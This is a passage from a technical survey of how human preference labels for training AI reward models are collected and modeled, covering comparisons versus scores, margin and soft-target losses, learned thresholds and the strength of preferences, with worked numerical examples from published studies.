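Training also tolerates a good deal of random error, because individual slips average out over thousands of labels. In the summary project, leaving out raters with poor agreement did not improve the reward model. At Anthropic, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, despite being trained on the raters' choices. But a mistake that most raters share, such as trusting a dead link, does not average out, and a high agreement rate can hide it.

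### Better responses are harder to tell apart

Comparisons get noisier as the assistant improves. In Llama 2's weekly batches, the share of comparisons marked "negligibly better / unsure" rose over time, while the share marked "significantly better" fell. The models that wrote the responses were improving, so raters more often had to choose between two good responses.

Raters' choices on these near-ties are close to guesses. On Meta's helpfulness test data, its helpfulness reward model predicted the rater's choice for 80.7% of pairs marked "significantly better" and 54.7% of pairs marked "negligibly better / unsure". Guessing would get 50%. The model may have missed subtle reasons for some choices in the second group, but raters also agreed with each other less when the two responses were similar.

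In the email example, if a better model halved every score gap between the four responses, the average agreement rate over the six pairs would fall from 68% to 57%, even with the same raters taking the same care. A falling agreement rate late in a project may therefore mean that the assistant has improved, and a developer who responds by firing raters could be fixing the wrong problem.

With rating scales, more responses get the top score as responses improve, so raters agree more often but their ratings distinguish less between responses. If two raters give every response a 5, they agree perfectly, but their labels give the reward model no information about which response to prefer. A falling agreement rate for choices and a rising one for ratings are therefore both poor guides to whether the labels are still useful.

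### Comparing and scoring the same things

Sorting scores gives an order, so scores contain everything that comparisons do and more. This guarantees that scores are at least as good as comparisons only if people make the same errors in both formats.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. For each of seven tasks, they randomly assigned 100 people to either compare items or give each item a number. They then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted a tie as half an error. Five tasks had known answers. For the other two, which involved taglines and search results, "error" means the share of answers on which people disagreed.

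| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age of a person in a photo | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between two cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of product taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
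| Relevance of image search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing two things led to fewer errors than scoring each one in six of seven tasks, and it took less time in all seven. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not make comparisons by scoring each thing and subtracting one score from the other.

For judging AI responses, the evidence is weaker than the count suggests. The big differences are for judgments of perception, about circles and piano notes. The taglines and search results are the most like intent judgments, and comparing did better on one and scoring on the other, with differences of two and four points. Comparing may also save less time per answer than it seems to, because the times are for a whole task. According to an early draft, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, the comparing version showed the same questions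 in pairs. If so, people may have given about half as many answers, which would account for most of the time saved. The draft also had comparing ahead in all seven tasks, with a gap of 29 points for city distances, compared with only 3 points in the later paper.

The researchers also estimated the true values by pooling the answers of five people at a time. For city distances, comparisons had roughly half the squared error of numerical answers (0.168 against 0.330). Their error was somewhat lower for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508) and about equal for spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350). Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks. The advantage for distances is larger than the raw error rates would suggest, probably because a typed number can be wrong by thousands of miles, and one such answer can badly distort an average of five. A 1-to-5 scale limits how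 far off an answer can be, so the result may not carry over to ratings of AI responses.

When two responses are nearly equal, the noise in a direct comparison must be about 20% smaller than the noise in the difference between two scores for the comparison to be as informative. This is because, if a rater's impressions have normally distributed noise, recording only which impression was higher keeps 2/π, or 64%, of the information about the gap that recording both as exact scores would give. When the responses are far apart, a comparison carries less information, so its noise must be smaller still.

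Shah and colleagues proved a more general version of this trade-off. They assume independent, normally distributed noise, the same for every rater, with every item or pair judged equally often. With d items and n answers, the average squared error per item is:

- σ_c² × d/n for scores, where σ_c is the typical size of the noise in a score
- σ² × d/n times a constant for comparisons, where σ is the noise in a comparison

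Both errors shrink at the same rate as answers accumulate, so once there are enough answers, which format is better depends only on the noise levels and the spread of quality among the items. The theory bounds the constant very loosely. If the items' qualities lie within one unit of noise of the average, the figures in the 2014 draft put it between 0.00002 and 10,000.

The draft's practical advice, to try both formats on a few items with known answers and measure the noise in each, is therefore more useful than its theorem. For intent judgments, people would have to study each response carefully to produce the known answers. This is slow, but a few hundred answers would be enough to detect a large difference in noise.

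Comparing responses had a larger advantage in recent tests with AI judges. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two AI models judged six candidate responses in each of 300 situations. Their judgments correlated at 0.71 when they compared the responses directly and at 0.36 when they scored each one separately. Under the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of k judgments has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one judgment, here the correlation between the two models. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about seven judgments per response with separate scores and 1.6 with comparisons.

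The gap in accuracy was much smaller, with the comparisons matching the majority of human rankings 73% of the time and the scores 63% to 69%. Much of the extra consistency was thus agreement between two AI models, which may share habits that people don't have. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) found a similar advantage when AI judges predicted people's emotional ratings of news items. A scale built from the judges' comparisons ordered pairs of items the same way as the human ratings 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than direct 1-to-7 scores did.

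### When badly calibrated scores still help

Even when raters use a scale in unknown ways, their scores can contain useful information beyond their order, contrary to what many researchers have concluded. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) proves this, assuming that each rater gives better items higher scores but may otherwise distort the scale in any way.

In the basic case, two raters each score one of two emails, A and B. Neither rater has compared the emails, so a method that uses only each rater's ordering can do no better than guess which is better. For example, a lenient rater would give A a 5 and B a 4, a strict rater would give A a 3 and B a 2, and each is randomly assigned one of the emails.

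1. If the lenient rater gets A, the scores are 5 for A and 2 for B. The higher score is right, and the difference is 3.
2. If the strict rater gets A, the scores are 3 for A and 4 for B. The higher score is wrong, and the difference is 1.

Always choosing the response with the higher score is right half the time, the same as guessing. Wang and Shah choose it with a probability that grows with the difference between the scores. One of their rules uses the probability (1 + w)/2, where w = d/(1 + d) and d is the difference. This rule picks A 87.5% of the time in the first case and 25% of the time in the second, for an average of 56%.

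This works for any pair of raters. A's leads in the two cases, 3 and −1, add up to 2, which equals the lenient rater's preference for A (5 − 4) plus the strict rater's (3 − 2). Both preferences are always positive when A is better, so if the two cases give opposite results, the correct one must have the bigger difference. A rule that gives more weight to bigger differences will therefore do better on average.

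The randomness is essential because, as Wang and Shah proved, no fixed rule beats guessing for every possible pair of raters. Taking the mean or median of many scores doesn't solve the problem either if different groups of raters score A and B. Wang and Shah also extended the method to longer lists, with each rater scoring two items. If all orders of the items are equally likely to begin with, the extended method recovers the full order more often than any method that uses only the raters' rankings.

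The gain is small, however. In their simulation of the two-item case, the rule above was right about 54.5% of the time when one rater's scores were always higher, compared with 50% for guessing. The rule protects against the worst raters but gives up a lot of accuracy with good ones. When both raters were perfectly calibrated, it was right about 62.5% of the time, while trusting the higher score would have been right every time.

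The theorem also doesn't account for the time and effort that rating takes. Wang and Shah had peer review in mind, where reviewers spend a long time on each paper. They exclude quick online tasks, where ranking is often faster and people's scores may contradict their own rankings. Rating AI responses falls somewhere between the two. A developer can also avoid the theorem's basic case by having one rater read both responses. Where that is possible, the theorem is a reason to keep any scores raters have given, but only a weak reason to collect scores instead of comparisons.

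Adjusting each rater's scores for strictness requires many scores per rater and a correct assumption about how the raters differ. Wang and Shah cite John Langford, a program chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, who tried normalizing reviewers' scores and found that it did significant harm.

### Combining ratings with comparisons

*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a single model that learns from both comparisons and ratings. Comparisons follow a generalized Bradley-Terry model, and each rating is treated as a comparison with an imaginary item. The model learns this item's latent score, called the neutral level, from the data. Ratings therefore provide the fixed reference point that comparisons lack. If the neutral level were 0.5, A and B would tend to get favorable ratings and C and D unfavorable ones.

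They tested it only in simulations, with 100 items. When a comparison cost the same as a rating, spending the budget on ratings alone, comparisons alone or an even mix recovered the true scores about equally well, with a slight edge for comparisons.

The mix won clearly under different conditions:

- A comparison cost three or eight times as much as a rating.
- A few items were far better than the rest.
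- The measure of success gave much more weight to the best items.
- The ratings came first, and the model used them to pick promising items to compare.

In one such simulation, the weighted correlation with the true scores was about 0.6 with either format alone and above 0.9 with a mix of the two. Any split that gave each format at least 10% of the budget did about as well.

Ratings quickly weed out bad items, but they can't separate the excellent ones, which all get the top rating. Pairwise comparisons can separate them, but randomly chosen pairs rarely contain two excellent items. With 100 items, only one random pair in 495 has both members in the top five. Using ratings to find the best items and then comparing those with each other avoids both problems.

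Some of the assumptions favor this result. The 0.9 figure comes from a budget of 100,000 units, which when split evenly is enough for 500 ratings of every item and 6,250 comparisons. But a response to a chatbot prompt typically gets one to five judgments. The comparisons-only version had no earlier ratings to guide it and chose its pairs at random, so part of the gain may come from choosing pairs well, which a developer could also do after a first round of comparisons. The model also gives all raters the same neutral level, so it leaves out the differences in strictness that Wang and Shah worried about.

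Shah and colleagues also found comparing faster than scoring, while Fageot and colleagues assume that comparing takes at least three times the effort. Neither is likely to be right for AI responses, because most of the time goes into reading. Judging a pair should therefore take about twice as long as rating one response, and a rater who has read both can score them and choose between them with little extra effort. Fageot and colleagues make a similar point about long videos and books. InstructGPT's raters already both scored and compared responses.

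## Does recording the strength of a preference help?

Recording how much a rater prefers one response over another takes little extra time, and it usually improves the reward model slightly. In the largest published test, on Meta's data for Llama 2, accuracy rose by half a percentage point. Smaller studies report bigger gains, but several of them used strength labels from AI models or simulations. Labels such as "slightly better" are also ambiguous, because a rater may choose one when the difference is small or when they are unsure which response is better.

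### The margin loss

The plain Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the score gap between the chosen response and the rejected one. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, subtracted a number called the margin from the gap first:

loss = −log(logistic(score gap − margin))

With a margin of 1, a pair whose scores differ by 1 has the same loss as a pair with equal scores and no margin, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. The margin depends on the rater's label, and the team tried two sets of margins.

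| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small margins | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Large margins | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

They then measured how often each reward model gave the higher score to the response the rater had chosen, using helpfulness pairs held out from training.

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
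|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margins | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margins | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Both sets helped most on the clearest pairs. The large margins did better there but lost accuracy on near-equal pairs, so the two sets performed almost equally overall.

These differences are small. Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each weekly batch, so the test set had at most about 14,000 pairs. If two reward models gave different answers on a tenth of them, chance would typically move the difference between their accuracies by about 0.3 points. The half-point gain is probably real, since margins helped in seven of the eight comparisons by label, but the 0.1-point difference between the two sets could easily be chance.

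Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, found a gain of similar size on Anthropic's conversations. The public version of that data set records only which response people preferred, so GPT-4 labeled the strength of the preferences, using four categories much like Meta's. Accuracy rose from 60.8% to 61.7% on the ordinary test set and from 64.3% to 65.6% on pairs that GPT-4 had labeled.

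Meta seems to have moved to a simpler method for Llama 3. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), it again collected four levels of preference strength, but treated "significantly better" and "better" as the same and discarded the rest. Meta therefore used strength to filter comparisons, as Anthropic did in its 2022 project.

### What a margin does to the scores

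A margin breaks the link between score gaps and probabilities. Suppose 75 of 100 raters choose A over some other response. Plain Bradley-Terry training settles at a gap of 1.10, because the logistic function of 1.10 is 75%. Now give every label a margin of 1. The votes for and against A then balance when

75 × logistic(1 − gap) = 25 × logistic(1 + gap)

The solution is a gap of about 1.78, which implies that 86% of raters choose A. With a margin of 3, the gap is 3.70, which implies 98%, even though the raters' choices are the same in all three cases.

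The distortion also varies from pair to pair, since the margin depends on the label. With the small margins, two pairs that both split 75 to 25 would get gaps of 1.78 and 1.10 if all the raters called the first difference significant and the second negligible. The gap now mixes how often raters choose a response with how strongly they say they prefer it, and the two can't be separated using the score alone. A developer who thinks strong preferences deserve larger rewards might want this, but the gap can no longer be read as a prediction of how often raters will choose each response.

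Margins also spread the scores out. A pair whose scores already differ by 3 gets only 5% of the maximum push to separate them further without a margin, but 50% with a margin of 3. Touvron and colleagues found that margins split the scores of the test responses into a high cluster and a low one, and that larger margins separated the clusters further. They recommended more work on calibration, since reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes. An assistant trained on these scores would gain a lot by moving a response from the low cluster to the high one, but rather little by improving a response that was already good.

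The reward model's scores were still useful for single responses. When three people rated each response from 1 to 7, the model's average score rose with their ratings.

### Weights, soft targets and ties

Another option is to multiply the loss by a weight instead of adjusting the gap. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) attributes this method to HelpSteer2, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. If all 100 raters report the same strength, the weight affects both sides equally and the gap stays at 1.10. Weights change the result when raters on opposite sides report different strengths.

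In the earlier college chatbot example, 80% of users would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students and 20% would strongly prefer to. If a slight preference has a weight of 1 and a strong one has a weight of 3, the vote is 80 to 60 against mentioning the grant. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a scheme with weights of 10 for much better, 3 for better and 1 for slightly better, which makes the vote 200 to 80 in favor. Weighting can therefore account for how much people care, which plain choices ignore, but whoever picks the weights can change the outcome.

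A soft target replaces the rater's choice with a probability:

loss = −p × log(logistic(gap)) − (1 − p) × log(logistic(−gap))

The loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals p. Afsharrad and colleagues give example targets of 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% for the four strengths, which correspond to gaps of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. In *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) favor soft targets partly because such targets set a finite gap even for a single vote.

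But soft targets can count the same doubt twice. If 75 raters choose A, 25 choose B, and all of them say "slightly better", each rating might set a target of 75% for the response that rater chose. The average target for A is then 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%, although the split vote alone would already reflect the weak preference with a target of 75%.

| Loss, when 75% choose A and all give the same strength | Fitted gap | Implied share choosing A |
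|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 1.10 | 75% |
| Margin of 1 | 1.78 | 86% |
| Weight of 3 | 1.10 | 75% |
| Soft target of 75% | 0.51 | 62.5% |

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes how to avoid this by setting the target to the share of raters who chose the response. This share estimates the probability itself, but each pair needs several raters.

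Kim and colleagues set a soft target for each pair of responses from the difference between their scores. In one data set the scores were GPT-4's ratings from 1 to 10, and in the other they were Reddit users' votes. They trained assistants with DPO, a method that skips the reward model, and GPT-4 graded the results out of 10. On the GPT-4 ratings, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.53 with soft targets and 7.40 with plain DPO. On the Reddit votes, it scored 7.23 with soft targets and 6.49 with plain DPO, which was lower than the 6.84 it scored before any preference training. The soft-target model's predicted probabilities were also better calibrated.

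Dropping weak preferences, as Anthropic did, helped on the Reddit votes but hurt on the GPT-4 ratings. Leaving out the 6% of pairs with equal ratings lowered the grade from 7.40 to 6.93, while leaving out 65% of the pairs lowered it to 7.07. Removing 6% of the pairs should not do more harm than removing 65%, so grades probably vary by several tenths between training runs. A gain of 0.13 is therefore weak evidence, though the gain of 0.74 on the Reddit votes is more convincing.

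Liu and colleagues use a target of 50% for ties, which pulls the two responses' scores together. They trained small reward models on 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties. Accuracy on similar pairs was about one point higher with 25% ties than with none. On RewardBench, mixtures with 25% to 75% ties scored between 1.2 points lower and 1.7 points higher than training without ties, with no clear pattern. Training on ties alone failed because a model can fit them all by giving every response the same score.

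Ties had a much larger effect on the predicted probabilities. The larger reward model's average log loss, measured against the probabilities of a strong reference model, fell from 6.5 without ties to 0.6 with 25% ties. A loss of 6.5 means the model was often confident where the reference model was not. Ties may keep a reward model from exaggerating small differences, even if they don't help it pick the better response.

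### Labels as estimates of what other people think

Liu and colleagues also offer a statistical justification for soft targets. They assume that converting raters' labels to numbers and averaging them over many raters gives the share of people who prefer the response. They compare this to a crowd guessing an ox's weight at an English fair, where the average of 787 guesses was 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198.

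Under this assumption, finer labels are less noisy. Suppose 75% of people prefer A:

1. With two labels, worth 0 and 1, three quarters of raters must answer 1. The variance of a label is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19.
2. With a tie option worth 0.5, half the raters can answer 1 and half can call a tie. The average is still 0.75, and the variance falls to 0.06.
3. With a "slightly better" option worth 0.75, every rater can pick it, and the variance is zero.

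The average loss is the same in each case, so all three lead to the same scores with unlimited data. For limited data, Liu and colleagues proved that finer labels give a Rademacher complexity no higher than binary labels do. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of models can fit random noise, and a lower value gives a tighter guarantee that accuracy on the training data will carry over to new data.

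In a test with labels simulated from a strong reward model, most of the benefit of recording preference strength came from adding a tie option. A small Llama model scored 76.7% on RewardBench when trained on binary labels, 80.2% with ties, 81.0% with five levels, and 81.9% with the strong model's exact probabilities. A small Gemma model scored 82.4% with binary labels, 85.8% with either ties or five levels, and 87.0% with exact probabilities.

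The simulation satisfied the assumption by design, but real raters may not satisfy it. In the example with 75 votes for A, where everyone said "slightly better", the labels averaged 62.5% rather than 75%. A rater who prefers the other response has no reason to report that most people prefer A.

Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. This gives the label a clear meaning, but raters would have to predict other people's choices, and might mark a response as better while personally preferring the other one. Asking for that prediction may be right for a product with many users, but it doesn't measure how much the difference matters to any of them.

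### Learning what the labels mean from the data

Afsharrad and colleagues object that people choose the margins, weights and soft targets by hand, without a model of how a rater picks a label. They use ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. In their model, the rater forms a noisy impression of the score gap, and thresholds divide the range of impressions into labels. Training fits the thresholds along with the scores.

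Suppose the labels are "B clearly", "B slightly", "A slightly" and "A clearly", with invented thresholds at −1, 0 and 1. A and B from the shortened emails have a score gap of 0.5, so the model predicts these labels:

| B clearly | B slightly | A slightly | A clearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 20% | 24% | 38% |

The probabilities of the two labels favoring A add up to 62%, the same as under Bradley-Terry. This method uses the strength labels and, unlike a margin, still lets the scores be converted to preference probabilities.

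Under this model, one four-way label carries about 1.3 times as much Fisher information (the measure from the section on rankings) about the gap between A and B as a plain choice does. For A and D it carries about 2.1 times as much, because the share of raters who say "clearly" still shows how large the difference is when almost everyone chooses A. Strength labels should therefore help most on easy pairs, which is where margins helped most in Llama 2. The calculation assumes that all raters share the same thresholds.

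Afsharrad and colleagues compared the losses on NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 data, where people had labeled each pair on a seven-level scale. They trained three base models on each data set and tested the reward models on RewardBench and a similar benchmark, RM-Bench. Averaging their results gives:

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Best of these four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% | 2 of 12 tests |
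| Weight | 76.8% | 62.0% | 2 of 12 tests |
| Soft target | 73.8% | 59.9% | 1 of 12 tests |
| Learned thresholds | 78.5% | 63.8% | 7 of 12 tests |

Learned thresholds did best overall, but no loss was best everywhere. Two other versions of the threshold method averaged about the same as the margin loss on RewardBench, so some of the best version's lead may come from trying three versions. In HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA ran its own comparison of such losses on responses that also had ratings.

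The 12 tests did not include a plain Bradley-Terry model, so they can't be used to measure what the strength labels added. In a separate test with one base model, the plain model made 433 errors on RewardBench and the threshold model made 282. When the plain model was wrong, it scored the worse response an average of 3.8 points higher, compared with 0.5 for the threshold model. These gaps are hard to compare because the threshold method penalizes large thresholds, which also tends to shrink the scores. The same gap may therefore mean a stronger preference in one model than in the other.

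### Why order is sometimes not enough

An argument from economics gives a more basic reason to record strength. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved that no training algorithm that sees only which response is better can always find the assistant a developer would like best. The proof is short:

1. Two assistants give the same responses except on two prompts. The first assistant does better on one prompt, and the second does better on the other.
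2. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt, but they disagree about which prompt matters more. They therefore prefer different assistants.
3. Their data are identical, because the data record only the better response for each prompt.
4. An algorithm has to return the same assistant for both, so it is wrong for one of them.

In one example, the first assistant earns 100 points for avoiding a dangerous medical error, and the second earns 0.2 points for a slightly better answer to each of two other prompts. The second assistant wins two of the three comparisons.

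Counting votes doesn't show how strong a preference is. Nearly everyone would choose correct medical advice over dangerous advice, and a response without a spelling mistake over the same response with one, so Bradley-Terry training would give both pairs a similar gap in scores. This problem arises even with a single person, whereas the earlier theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues was about people who want different things.

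Recording the strength of a preference matters only if the assistant can't give the best response to every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum checked for this by following 100 validation pairs through a DPO training run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than at the start. So training does make trade-offs, and pairwise choices contain no information about which ones are worth making.

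The theorem's standard is strict because the algorithm must find the best assistant for every possible preference and every possible set of assistants. A single bad case is enough to prove that no algorithm can. The theorem doesn't show how often such cases occur or how serious they are. If most prompts matter about equally, choices alone may be good enough.

Developers can also get the missing information elsewhere. A company could decide that medical prompts count ten times as much as requests for poems, and it probably knows more than a rater about who asks these questions and what depends on the answers. This weighting wouldn't capture differences within a category, such as between a missing deadline in one shortened email and a clumsy sentence in another.

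### Asking raters what a better response is worth

Whitfill and Slocum instead ask raters how much they would pay to get the better response rather than the worse one. Unlike "slightly better", dollar amounts have a definite scale, since $5 is five times $1. They proved that training on these amounts finds the best assistant, given enough data and assuming that the rater values every dollar equally.

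Five raters, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, made over 25,000 of these judgments on conversations from Anthropic's data and from Arena. The raters estimated that naming an amount made each item take 6% to 10% longer. In one pair given a high amount, one response explained common data structures and the other was just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error. In a pair given a low amount, both responses defined "nuclear family" correctly, and the better one was more formal and informative.

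Whitfill and Slocum then trained one model on the amounts and another on the choices. The first had 56% less squared error in predicting held-out amounts. They take this as a sign that the amounts contain real information, but the comparison favors the first model because it was trained to minimize squared error. If the amounts were pure noise, that model would learn to predict values near the average, and its error would equal the variance of the amounts. The model trained on choices would still predict a range of gaps, and if those predictions varied as much as the amounts did, its error would be twice as large. A 50% reduction could therefore appear even if the amounts contained no information about strength.

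They also found that the amounts cluster more tightly around the middle than a logistic distribution would, and they count this as evidence against Bradley-Terry. But this finding doesn't test the model, which assumes logistic noise in repeated judgments of one pair and assumes nothing about how gaps are spread across thousands of different pairs.

Whitfill and Slocum ran the most direct experiment, using pairs of assistants that differed on only three prompts so that raters could say which assistant they preferred overall. Training on amounts that recorded the strength of each preference picked the rater's favorite in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices alone. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on amounts was right 92% of the time and training on choices 33%. Choices alone were still enough in most cases. Whitfill and Slocum had also piloted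 several designs and expanded the one that looked promising, which tends to exaggerate results.

In a second experiment, a reward model supplied exact preference strengths for a large data set, and training on them gave an average reward 50% higher than training on choices. Real raters are much noisier, so this gain is closer to an upper limit. The third experiment used the amounts that people had given.

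| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by dollar amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

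As the theory predicts, the results were better on important differences and worse on style. But both models picked the preferred response only about half the time, which is no better than guessing. The results also depended heavily on one training setting, which controls how far the assistant may move from its starting point. At a looser setting, the scores were 50% for choices and 65% for amounts. At a stricter one, both were 34%. The two models scored within half a point of each other on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

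One weakness of the data is that the payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which real and hypothetical payments were not very different. If a rater exaggerated every amount by the same factor, it would do no harm, because Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation. Exaggeration would matter if it varied by topic, for instance if raters readily promised large sums for medical advice that they did not need themselves.

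Dividing by the standard deviation also assumes that every rater saw an equally important mix of prompts. A rater who got many serious medical questions would have those high values scaled down. With five raters and no overlap in the training data, it is hard to separate a rater's habits from the prompts they saw. On a small separate set, the raters agreed about 67% of the time. Some raters also answered a different question, valuing each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1, and the data set combines both kinds of answer.

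### Importance or confidence?

A strong preference can mean that the difference between two responses matters or that the rater is sure which is better. These often go together, but not always. A rater comparing a response with a copy of it that has a typo is sure which is better but hardly cares. If two responses recommend different doses of a medicine and the rater doesn't know which dose is right, the rater cares a lot about the difference but isn't sure which response is better.

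The right kind of strength rating depends on the loss. Soft targets need the rater's confidence, since they represent how often people would choose a response. Margins and weights make more sense with importance, since they set how much a difference counts. If a rater marks the response without the typo as "slightly better" because the typo is trivial, a soft target of 65% trains the reward model to predict that 35% of people would prefer the response with the typo. If the rater marks it "significantly better" because the choice is obvious, a margin of 3 makes the typo count as much as a missing deadline.

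Existing labels don't separate how much a difference matters from how sure the rater is. Meta's lowest label, "negligibly better / unsure", combines them. Meta's reward models predicted choices much better for pairs with stronger labels, so the labels reflect how predictable a choice is. That could mean they reflect either importance or certainty, because important differences are often easier to see.

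Preference strength estimated from choices mostly reflects confidence about which response is better. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data and measured the strength of each preference as the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, averaged across the models. For about a quarter of the pairs, this gap was negative, meaning the models on average favored the response that the rater had rejected. In one such pair, the rater had chosen "That's a tough one" over a full answer about how to study for a test. GPT-4 agreed with the rater on 96% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gaps, 54% of the pairs near zero and 16% of the 500 with the most negative gaps. This is a good way to find mistakes, but it can't distinguish a trivial improvement from a vital one if raters choose both equally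 often.

In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) use a version of the Bradley-Terry model where each prompt has its own noise level. The probability of a choice depends on the score gap divided by the noise. Doubling both leaves every probability the same, so choices alone can't distinguish a large difference that is hard to judge from a small one that is easy to judge. Strength labels could separate the two cases, but not with a single comparison per prompt, and most prompts in their data have only one distinct pair of responses. They therefore estimate the noise from features of the prompt. Their method won about two thirds of its comparisons with plain DPO, as judged by a reward model, but it also corrected for response length, so the gain can't be attributed to strength labels alone.

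Raters may also use the same words differently. OpenAI's summary team needed a separate confidence cutoff for each rater, which suggests that the same rating meant different things from different people. Afsharrad and colleagues found that shifting labels by one level barely changed their reward model's accuracy, because the learned thresholds moved to compensate. But they learned one set of thresholds for all raters, which can't fit both a rater who chooses "significantly better" only when the other response is very bad and a rater who chooses it often.

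*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by comparing strengths only within one rater's answers. It also doesn't ask raters for strength, because rating it takes effort and people find it hard to judge their own certainty. It can use speed instead, since people tend to answer faster when they have a strong preference. The method ranks a rater's choices from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to the faster ones. In simulations, it matched plain Bradley-Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. Long chatbot responses take longer to read however strong the preference is, so the method would need to compare choices on texts of similar length.

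*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences (2025)* uses judgments of which of two preferences is stronger, instead of ratings on a scale. The two preferences may concern different prompts. The gap for the weaker preference becomes the minimum margin for the stronger one. Raters don't need to agree on what "slightly" means, and their judgments connect prompts that ordinary choices leave separate. But each judgment covers two pairs, so a rater may have to read four responses.

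An easier change would be to ask raters how sure they are of each preference and how much the difference matters. The first answer could set the soft target, and the second could set the pair's weight.

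## Why do scores given one at a time disagree with choices between two?

A rater who gives one response a 5 and another a 4 will often choose the second, or call a tie, when shown the two together. A rater who gives both the same score may still prefer one. Much of this disagreement is ordinary noise. The rest arises because raters judge a single response against the request but mostly compare two responses with each other, and because a scale with five or seven points can't record small differences.

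### Different raters for each format

The best-known test is in *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), which used 500 pairs of responses written by Alpaca-7B, a small early assistant. Of the 26 raters recruited on Mechanical Turk, 13 scored the 1,000 responses one at a time, from 1 to 7. The other 13 saw the pairs and picked the better response or chose "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". Both groups had the same guidelines, which covered accuracy, coherence and harmlessness.

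Four raters judged each item, and the team combined the answers of three of them. For choices, the team took the majority vote. For scores, it rounded the average to a whole number and counted the response with the higher result as the scorers' preference.

| | Choice: tie | Choice: response 1 | Choice: response 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% | 40.8% |
| Response 1 scored higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% | 29.1% |
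| Response 2 scored higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% | 30.0% |
| Total | 30.9% | 32.0% | 37.1% | 100% |

Scores and choices match in the three cells on the diagonal, which add up to 40.6% of pairs. Bansal and colleagues call the other 59.4% inconsistent, but in most of these, one format gave a tie and the other a winner (45.0% of all pairs). The two formats gave opposite winners in only 14.2% of all pairs. When both gave a winner, it was the same one about two times in three.

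However, 40.6% is not far above chance. If the scores were unrelated to the choices and the totals in the table stayed the same, the two formats would still match 33% of the time (0.408 × 0.309 + 0.291 × 0.320 + 0.300 × 0.371). The observed rate is about a tenth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The format may not explain all of the mismatch, because the choosers also disagreed with each other. Bansal and colleagues compared the fourth chooser with the combined answer of the other three and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Under the same rule, scores and choices agreed 63.1% of the time (40.6% plus half of 45.0%), so the scorers agreed with the choosers about as often as one chooser agreed with the rest. The two groups of three should have agreed somewhat more often than that, because a combined answer is steadier than one person's.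 The format therefore probably had some effect, but this experiment can't show that it was large. That would have required a second group to make the same 500 choices.

The scale also produced ties. Scores of 5, 5 and 4 average 4.67, and scores of 5, 5 and 6 average 5.33, but both round to 5. About 80% of the responses scored above 4, and many got a 7, which left little room to separate good responses from very good ones.

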